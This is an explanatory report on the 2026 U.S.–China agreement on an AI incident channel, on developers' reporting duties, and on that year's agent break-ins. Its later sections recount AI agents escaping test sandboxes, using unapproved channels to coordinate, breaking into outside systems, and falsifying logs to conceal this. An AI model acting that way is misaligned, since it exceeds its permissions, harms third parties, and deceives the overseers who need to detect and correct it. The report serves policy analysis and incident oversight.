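# U.S.–China Notification of AI Incidents: The Talks, and the Gap Between What States and AI Developers Must Report

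## What is an AI incident warning between states, and why would the United States and China want one?

An AI incident warning between states is a message from one government to another about an AI incident. Such an incident occurs when the behaviour, misuse or theft of an artificial intelligence system causes harm or nearly does. In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful AI models, agreed to set up a line to communicate about such incidents.

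A company, rather than an army, could cause the kind of incident that motivates these warnings. Suppose an American developer (a company that trains and runs advanced AI models, also called a lab) is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a browser or a command line. During the test, the agent gets onto the open internet and then into the control network of a Chinese power grid. Engineers in China see an intruder in a system whose failure would black out a city. They may be able to trace it to servers in the United States, but they cannot tell that nobody in the United States wanted it there. The problem would be the same if the countries were reversed.

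Parts of this have already happened. In 2026, agents built by the American developer OpenAI broke into outside systems, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

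### How an accident comes to look like an attack

A person gives an AI agent a goal. The agent's model produces a step, such as opening a page or running a command, then software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. This can go on for hours without anyone reading the steps. Training and technical restrictions, such as a test network with no route to the internet, keep the agent to its task, but both can fail. If a step outside those restrictions would bring the goal nearer, and training has not made such steps rare enough, the agent may take it without being asked.

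Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the same result could come from an autonomous system that malfunctions or that an outsider has compromised, as well as from one that exceeds its instructions. A compromised system is especially awkward because there is a real attacker, but the address in the victim's records belongs to someone else.

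Attribution means working out who caused an intrusion and whether they intended it. Investigators begin with the network addresses, commands and software that the intruder left behind. An address leads to a server, but the server is often rented, and anyone could be renting it. Intruders can also falsify records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Open-weight models also complicate attribution, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can then run or alter the models outside the developer's view. If Washington established that a Chinese open-weight model had caused the damage, it would still know almost nothing about who had been running it.

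Intent is even harder to determine. An AI agent that has escaped from a test and one that a military unit has deployed may use the same commands against the same flaw. The victim would need the agent's instructions, the test set-up and the developer's logs to tell the two cases apart. These are all in the other country, and better forensics on the victim's side will not uncover them quickly.

According to American and Chinese experts whose proposals The Straits Times described, if one country's AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, the other country's government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. One of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity without a human decision, and that the other country could mistake the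 response for an attack and retaliate before it understands what happened.

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how an AI incident could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. An agent might get into military or nuclear command systems, and the United States' 2022 Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. This scenario is speculative, because an agent would have to reach such a system, the defenders would have to notice and misread the intrusion, and a leader would have to choose force on thin evidence. The intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia did not test this sequence, since Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, whereas the United States and China are already suspicious of each other.

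A warning could supply the information the victim lacks. Jiang proposes a military hotline. As The Straits Times describes it, the government whose system had misbehaved could say early on that the episode was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still investigating, so that the other side did not take it for an act of state. But such a message is easy to send, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. 杨 and 张, in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War"), a commentary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, write that both sides might learn restraint from repeated ambiguous episodes, but that the ambiguity can also provoke retaliation or give cover to a deliberate attacker. An assurance alone is therefore probably of little use. A warning is much more useful if it includes technical details that let the victim find the agent and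 shut it out.

The other objection is that a warning line may be too slow. The two countries already have a military crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to take American calls on it in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to the structure of the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If Freeman is right, a new line would do little when automated defences exchange attacks within minutes. It would help mainly when an intrusion comes to light over a week and officials are still arguing about what it was.

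### Why both governments might want it anyway

杨 and 张 argue that cyber conflict favours the attacker so heavily that even the country with the world's best models remains exposed, which gives both sides a motive for restraint over power grids, communications and financial networks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for Washington, compared AI to any other cross-border activity and said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

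A line between the two governments can carry questions as well as warnings, and the need for one may extend beyond runaway agents. Erica Lonergan, writing in the national security magazine War on the Rocks (2026), mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. She gives the episode a single sentence, so it is hard to know how close the two countries came to war. In her account, the danger was that one government believed something false about the other, not that an agent had broken into anything. A government can check such a belief quickly and easily by asking the right office.

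The United States and China both worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, but in Lonergan's reading, China also treats AI as a threat to the security of the regime and the Party. Washington might not consider an event an incident even if Beijing regards it as grave for that reason.

### Hotline, notification duty, confidence-building measure, arms control

News reports conflate several different arrangements. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, for instance, uses "hotline" and "notification system" for the same proposal. The differences matter because they determine what either government can hold the other to.

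A hotline is a permanent communication link between designated offices. The states agree on who will answer and how they will communicate, but not on what they must tell each other. The United States and the Soviet Union created theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

A notification duty requires a government that learns of a certain kind of event to tell the other government, usually within a set time. The message itself is a notification, whether or not the sender had promised to send it. Unlike a hotline, a notification duty needs a definition of the event and a notification threshold, which is a test for whether the event is serious enough to pass on.

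An AI incident warning is one kind of confidence-building measure. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding measures that reduce opacity and ease communication between rivals, meant to make accidental or inadvertent escalation less likely. Unlike arms control, they don't limit the weapons or technology that states may build, keep or use. Arms-control treaties also commonly include ways of verifying that the parties comply.

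These terms are confusing partly because "hotline" and "notification duty" describe what governments do, while "confidence-building measure" and "arms control" describe the kind of commitment behind it. A hotline is normally a confidence-building measure. A promise to notify can be one too, or it can be part of an arms-control treaty, as are many of the notifications that the American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers send each other. The centers are a pair of offices with a secure line, which date from a 1987 agreement.

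Judging by the wording so far, the U.S.–China arrangement is both a hotline and a confidence-building measure. Bessent first proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, which sounded more demanding. The next day he spoke of "an incident line" for constant communication, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The summit produced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A communication channel consists of an agreed line and contact points, the offices in each government that send, receive and answer messages. It does not oblige either side to send anything, and the published wording contains no promise to do so.

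Lonergan classifies the arrangement the same way. She does not count it as arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance of AI power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. She doubts that arms control for AI is feasible at all. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in a successor. AI is also a general-purpose technology, which makes cheating hard to detect and states unwilling to disclose what they have. Neither government knows how much military advantage it would be giving up.

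The remaining option, a warning channel, is modest, and much of its appeal is that it asks neither country to slow down. President Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. But a voluntary measure is easy to drop. Lonergan gives the example of Russia, which stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Still, she sees some use even in a broken arrangement, since a rival's departure from agreed practices may be an early warning of worse behavior.

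### What kind of event?

Neither government's published wording defines an incident. The White House referred to "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses to mean AI in general, although researchers usually reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gave the new term the old one's definition in American law, which is broad enough to include spam filters. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, so the meaning may narrow.

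Whatever the label, at least three kinds of event could go over the channel, and they give governments very different reasons to speak.

In an accident during development or testing, an AI system does something its developer did not want. The grid case is an example. A warning is most useful in such accidents, because the victim cannot get the facts anywhere else and the government sending the warning has little reason to withhold them beyond embarrassment and some trade secrets.

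When someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, the usefulness of a warning channel depends on who is responsible. A government that runs a cyber operation against a rival will not announce it, so the channel could carry at most a complaint afterwards. The two governments' interests are much closer when the attackers are criminals or terrorists. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and Bessent has listed cyber and biological weapons in the hands of such actors among the threats he sees.

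In the strict sense, stealing an AI model means copying its trained parameters, which lets the thief run it without the developer's safeguards. A government might well want to warn others if the stolen model was good at breaking into computers. But Washington would often suspect China first. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one's own model on the output of someone else's. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Distillation is theft only in a looser sense, because it doesn't copy the original parameters. Still, the dispute makes it hard to imagine an American official telling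 Beijing about a stolen model, especially since doing so would tell a rival what to look for.

Some events fit none of these categories, such as a market crash that many trading systems cause together. Tsinghua CISS uses a scheme from the International AI Safety Report that divides risks into misuse, malfunction and "systemic risks", the last of which covers such a crash. The scheme has no separate category for theft.

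### The reporting gap

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and AI developers will often learn of an incident before their government does. The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they notified each other about, but the most advanced AI research, as Al-Sayed points out, takes place in private companies. Some of the recent intrusions came to light only because the companies reported themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling each other. Such a requirement is a reporting duty, meaning that a developer is legally obliged to inform a public authority within a set time. The reporting gap is the difference between what one state expects to hear from another and what that other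 state's developers must tell their own government. For example, if an American developer discovers that its AI agent has gained access to a Chinese power grid, the US government can notify China only after the developer reports the incident.

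## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Over three years and two American presidencies, the United States and China have agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Both governments put this in writing in September 2026, but only in a few lines that leave the practical questions open. In November, American officials described a further understanding about military AI, but their spoken accounts are the only record of it.

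### A failed meeting and a statement on nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2024

The idea of an emergency line for AI came up when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting one, and they authorised the talks that opened in Geneva in May 2024.

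Those talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. It soon moved the conversation to export controls, the American rules on which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". So in 2024 the two governments didn't yet agree that an AI system might do serious damage without anyone intending it, which is the premise of a warning channel.

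Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons and that the statement was simply "a good place to start", according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The White House acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about chips.

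The Lima statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to that wording and still put AI into other parts of nuclear command and control, such as the sensors that detect a launch and the networks that carry orders. Some descriptions of the statement are therefore too broad, including one in the Los Angeles Times, which calls it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

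Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

### The talks restart, May to September 2026

Sullivan and the newspaper both date the change of mind to the spring of 2026, when the American developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. On 10 May, days before Trump flew to Beijing, a senior American official said that the White House wanted a channel but that its form was "yet to be determined".

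On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Beijing summit to hold a government dialogue on AI. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he did not mention incidents or a channel.

The two governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis explains that this was practical because the trade teams had been through many rounds of consultations and already had a fairly frequent and stable way of talking to each other. The Geneva talks had followed the model of diplomacy and scientific exchange and had no such routine. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited Reuters as reporting that the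 first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the "notification mechanism" to Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. By the next day, it had become "an incident line".

Chinese officials said much less about the same meeting. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Four days after the proposal, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong listed the round's results, including tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), his only comment on AI was that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.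 He did not mention incidents or a duty to notify.

### The two official texts

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its passages on AI. Xinhua published China's list of eight "deliverables and understandings" on the 26th, with AI as the seventh item.

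| Subject | White House fact sheet | China's official list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term" super intelligence for "the applicable emerging technologies" | No such clause; the list uses "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" a China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
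| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The clauses on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so the negotiators probably agreed on a common English text and each side then inserted its own term for the technology. The difference between "by" and "in" November hardly matters.

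According to the White House, Xi accepted the term "super intelligence", but Beijing's list a day later still used "AI". For now both terms cover the same things. If Washington adopts a narrower legal definition of "super intelligence", the American text could cover fewer incidents than the Chinese text.

In their AI clauses, neither government defines an incident, names a contact point, sets a deadline for sending or answering a warning, or says what should happen after one arrives. The only date is for the dialogue, so the channel could open in a month or in three years without either side breaking its word. The clauses also don't connect the two, for example by having the dialogue work out how the channel should run. The White House was more precise about other results of the visit, reporting that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028.

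After the eight numbered points on China's list, Xinhua reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The governments have not said whether a warning about a military AI system would go through that arrangement or the AI channel.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*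 (2026) instead reports that the countries "are establishing" the channel so that each can promptly warn the other.

This is closer to his proposal of 20 September than to the text both governments had published. If one side has a serious incident and stays silent, a channel for prompt alerts about such incidents has failed, but a channel for "communication" may not have. The word "serious" also suggests a threshold for notification, although Bessent did not say what it would be. Still, this was one American official's hope, and the Chinese government has not published anything similar. The speech shows that the channel was unfinished on 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit.

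### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent, Trump and the Chinese government have each given different accounts of what the leaders concluded about AI.

Bessent's account is the most specific. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule covers every military decision, down to a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major actions and would leave many other decisions to machines. Later in the interview, Bessent gave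 a third version, that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved, which would allow software to run an operation after a person launched it.

Any of these rules would be far broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Unlike the incident channel, they would restrict how each side may use its forces. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action or how much a person must do to be involved.

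Meanwhile, both militaries are moving towards more autonomy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended, U.S. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Trump was less specific than Bessent. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he said the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He didn't name any guardrails or regulations. He may have meant the military understanding, the September channel, or something officials have yet to negotiate.

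The official Chinese account is the most cautious. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi was saying what should happen, and he had said almost the same thing at the White House in September. His statement is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account also includes a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, without details. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan", but Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) describes it as a plan for the relationship as a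 whole.

So far, the only public source for this rule is an American television interview, and a Chinese commander could not be held to a rule that his own government has never published. Bessent may still have been reporting something Xi accepted, since leaders often agree to things in conversation that their officials are slow to write down.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. News coverage of the following days does not appear to mention a separate session of officials or a channel ready to carry messages.

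### What each government wants from the talks

In September, Bessent said he wanted transparency between the two leading AI powers. By November, he was emphasizing the danger from China more. He told CNBC that the growing number of foreign AI models was "predominantly Chinese", that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier.

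This is factually wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian government portal in 2026 ran on OpenAI's models. The channel to Beijing would also be of little help against the threat Bessent described. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, and when a criminal uses one in an attack, the Chinese government may know no more about it than the American government does. The channel would be more useful for an accident inside a Chinese company, where someone in China has the logs.

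Trump has been less consistent. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he had earlier dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". None of his remarks suggests he would accept a limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

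Chinese officials speak of human control of AI, but they do not seem to mean slower progress. They regularly pair AI's development with its governance. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", and in May Guo had spoken of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. China gives up little by calling for human control, because the phrase commits Beijing to nothing that an outsider could measure. It also lets Xi appear the more responsible leader while Trump talks of hoaxes.

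Chinese suspicion of American motives has persisted since Geneva. In July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026). They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever the talks produced, and so far they have been right.

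### Chips and distillation

The AI clauses in the September texts do not mention chips, although the Chinese delegation had wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva. The analysts at Fudan University had expected export controls to come up again because they are a trade matter and trade negotiators were now in charge. In Shenzhen, the subject was again missing from Trump's opening remarks and the Chinese account, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, though it had been one of the most closely watched issues before the meeting.

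No official seems to have explained publicly why chips were left out, but it is probably because the two sides could not agree on them. The American government treats its lead in chips as the basis of its lead in AI. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Washington therefore has little reason to relax its chip controls in return for a communication channel, and Beijing would not want to sign an AI agreement that appeared to accept those controls. Leaving chips out allowed each side to agree to the channel without conceding anything, as it had with the Lima statement.

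The dispute has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

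Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent is therefore asking Beijing for openness about AI accidents while running one of the two bodies behind the newest limits on China's AI industry. He told CNBC that competition and the rule on military AI were "two very different" matters. Xi still spoke of cooperation on AI three days after the new limits, which gives Bessent some support, but that is a short test, and China had reasons to keep the mood friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so.

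The AI dialogue runs through the trade consultations, so it is vulnerable if relations worsen. A government that wanted to retaliate over chips could cancel a round of trade talks, and the AI discussion would be cancelled too. The trade teams were a sensible choice in May because they were in frequent contact, but that is an advantage only while the two governments are still talking. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

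The dispute over distillation is harder to separate from the incident channel than the dispute over chips. American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation only twelve days before Bessent's proposal. Asia Times had reported in July that intellectual property protection would be near the top of the summit's agenda, but the summit's AI clauses don't address it. The accused firms include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the developers whose accidents Washington would most want to hear about. If Beijing passed on a report from one of these firms, American officials would be getting information from a company they had called malicious, through a government they think probably knew what the company was doing.

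The accusation also complicates Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. To test whether a model can break into a power grid, a developer needs to know how to get the model to use that ability, and may need to show examples of what it produced. American companies that believe their Chinese competitors train on their models' output will probably share very little of that knowledge or those examples. The two governments could still compare general methods, such as which dangers to test for and how long before release to test.

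### Is the modest result worth having?

Most people who followed the September summit thought it achieved little. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called it "short on breakthroughs" and more pomp than substance. Analysts cited by DNA India argued that competition over AI, chips and rare earths leaves room only for symbolic agreements.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the results were limited but said they may already be close to the most the U.S.–China relationship allows, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure.

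The events of 2026 mostly support McGuire, though they also show that the limit can change. In May, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later, the two governments had a named dialogue and had agreed in principle on a channel. Fear of one new model seems to have started that change, and break-ins by AI agents over the summer probably contributed, so another serious incident might advance the channel more than another summit would.

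Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause major physical or financial damage, such as an AI system disabling a hospital in an unintended cyberattack. Warning each other of such incidents would be a much smaller task than governing AI, and a feasible one for governments that distrust each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a channel could stay useful even when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect the sensitive information they share through it. Neither government has said publicly how they would do that. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

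## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who knew what, and when?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during training and testing, without anyone at those companies intending it. Where the dates are public, the developer often found out weeks or months later, and several victims learned of the break-in only from the developer. Even under a strict reporting duty, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

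The table gives the dates for each case. Delays run from the day of the event, and a range means the developer gave only the month. "Unclear" means a date is missing.

| Developer and target | Event | Developer knew | Victim knew | Government told | Public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | Unclear | Break-in: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | 9 days to developer; 10 days until OpenAI's role was public |
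| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the U.S.) | By 12 August | 11 September | Email sent 10 September | Late September | Up to 54 days to developer; 83 to government; at least 96 to public |
| OpenAI: U.S. government sites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI warned the agencies; date unclear | 25 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two on 27 July; third unclear | Unclear | 30 July | For the earliest case, 85–114 days to developer; 91–120 to public |
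| Google: three companies | May | By late July | Unclear | Google says it told authorities; date unclear | 18 September | 110–140 days to public |
| Meta: target unclear | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | Unclear | Before 18 September | Unclear |

### Why the developers noticed so late

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. The agents were not supposed to have an open route to the internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they found one on 8 July and searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they got into part of Hugging Face's live systems.

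Some people at OpenAI had seen early signs of this. Late in May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the same kind of test and said the test could continue. Another alarm on 5 July led them to an internal server that the agents had taken over. They shut it down and closed the gaps they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

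It is hard to name a single day on which OpenAI "knew". The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and stopping the tests then might have prevented it. The ambiguity would also affect any reporting deadline, because a company can notice strange activity on its own network weeks before it learns of a victim. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it.

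Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the incident had affected its data. It did not yet know that its agents were the intruders. On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's internal systems prompted a new investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim for help.

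The two companies had been investigating different sides of the same event, and they worked out what had happened within a day of sharing their findings. They were able to share them because they already did business with each other. An American developer and a Chinese power company would probably have no such contact. If their governments had a channel, Beijing could send the name of a server it had found in a victim's records, and Washington could ask American developers whether any recognised it.

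Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's account. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alarm of 27 June and the discovery of 20 July. The evidence on what the company knew, and when, therefore comes mainly from the company.

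OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, the earliest in April, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

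Anthropic had records of the April runs all along, and once it searched them for this problem, it found all three incidents in about a day. It acknowledges that live monitoring or a more thorough review of the records would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in much the same way, while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. The review now reaches back to November 2025. It covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Any incident it finds from the start of that period would be about a year old by the time anyone heard of it.

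### What the victims saw

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly noticed the break-in on its own. Anthropic managed to reach two of its three victims, and neither had detected anything. One of the three was a security company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency.

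Many accidents of this kind would pass without a crisis, because a victim who doesn't notice an accident can't mistake it for a foreign attack. The danger could come months later, if investigators searching old records during a period of tension found traces of an American AI agent in a Chinese network. An explanation from Washington would then look like an excuse, whereas an early warning would be far more believable because it came before the victim had found anything.

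### Eighty-three days to an Australian inbox

The Medicare case has the fullest public timeline because Australia's government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out by date. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency it had found no sign of access to patients' records.

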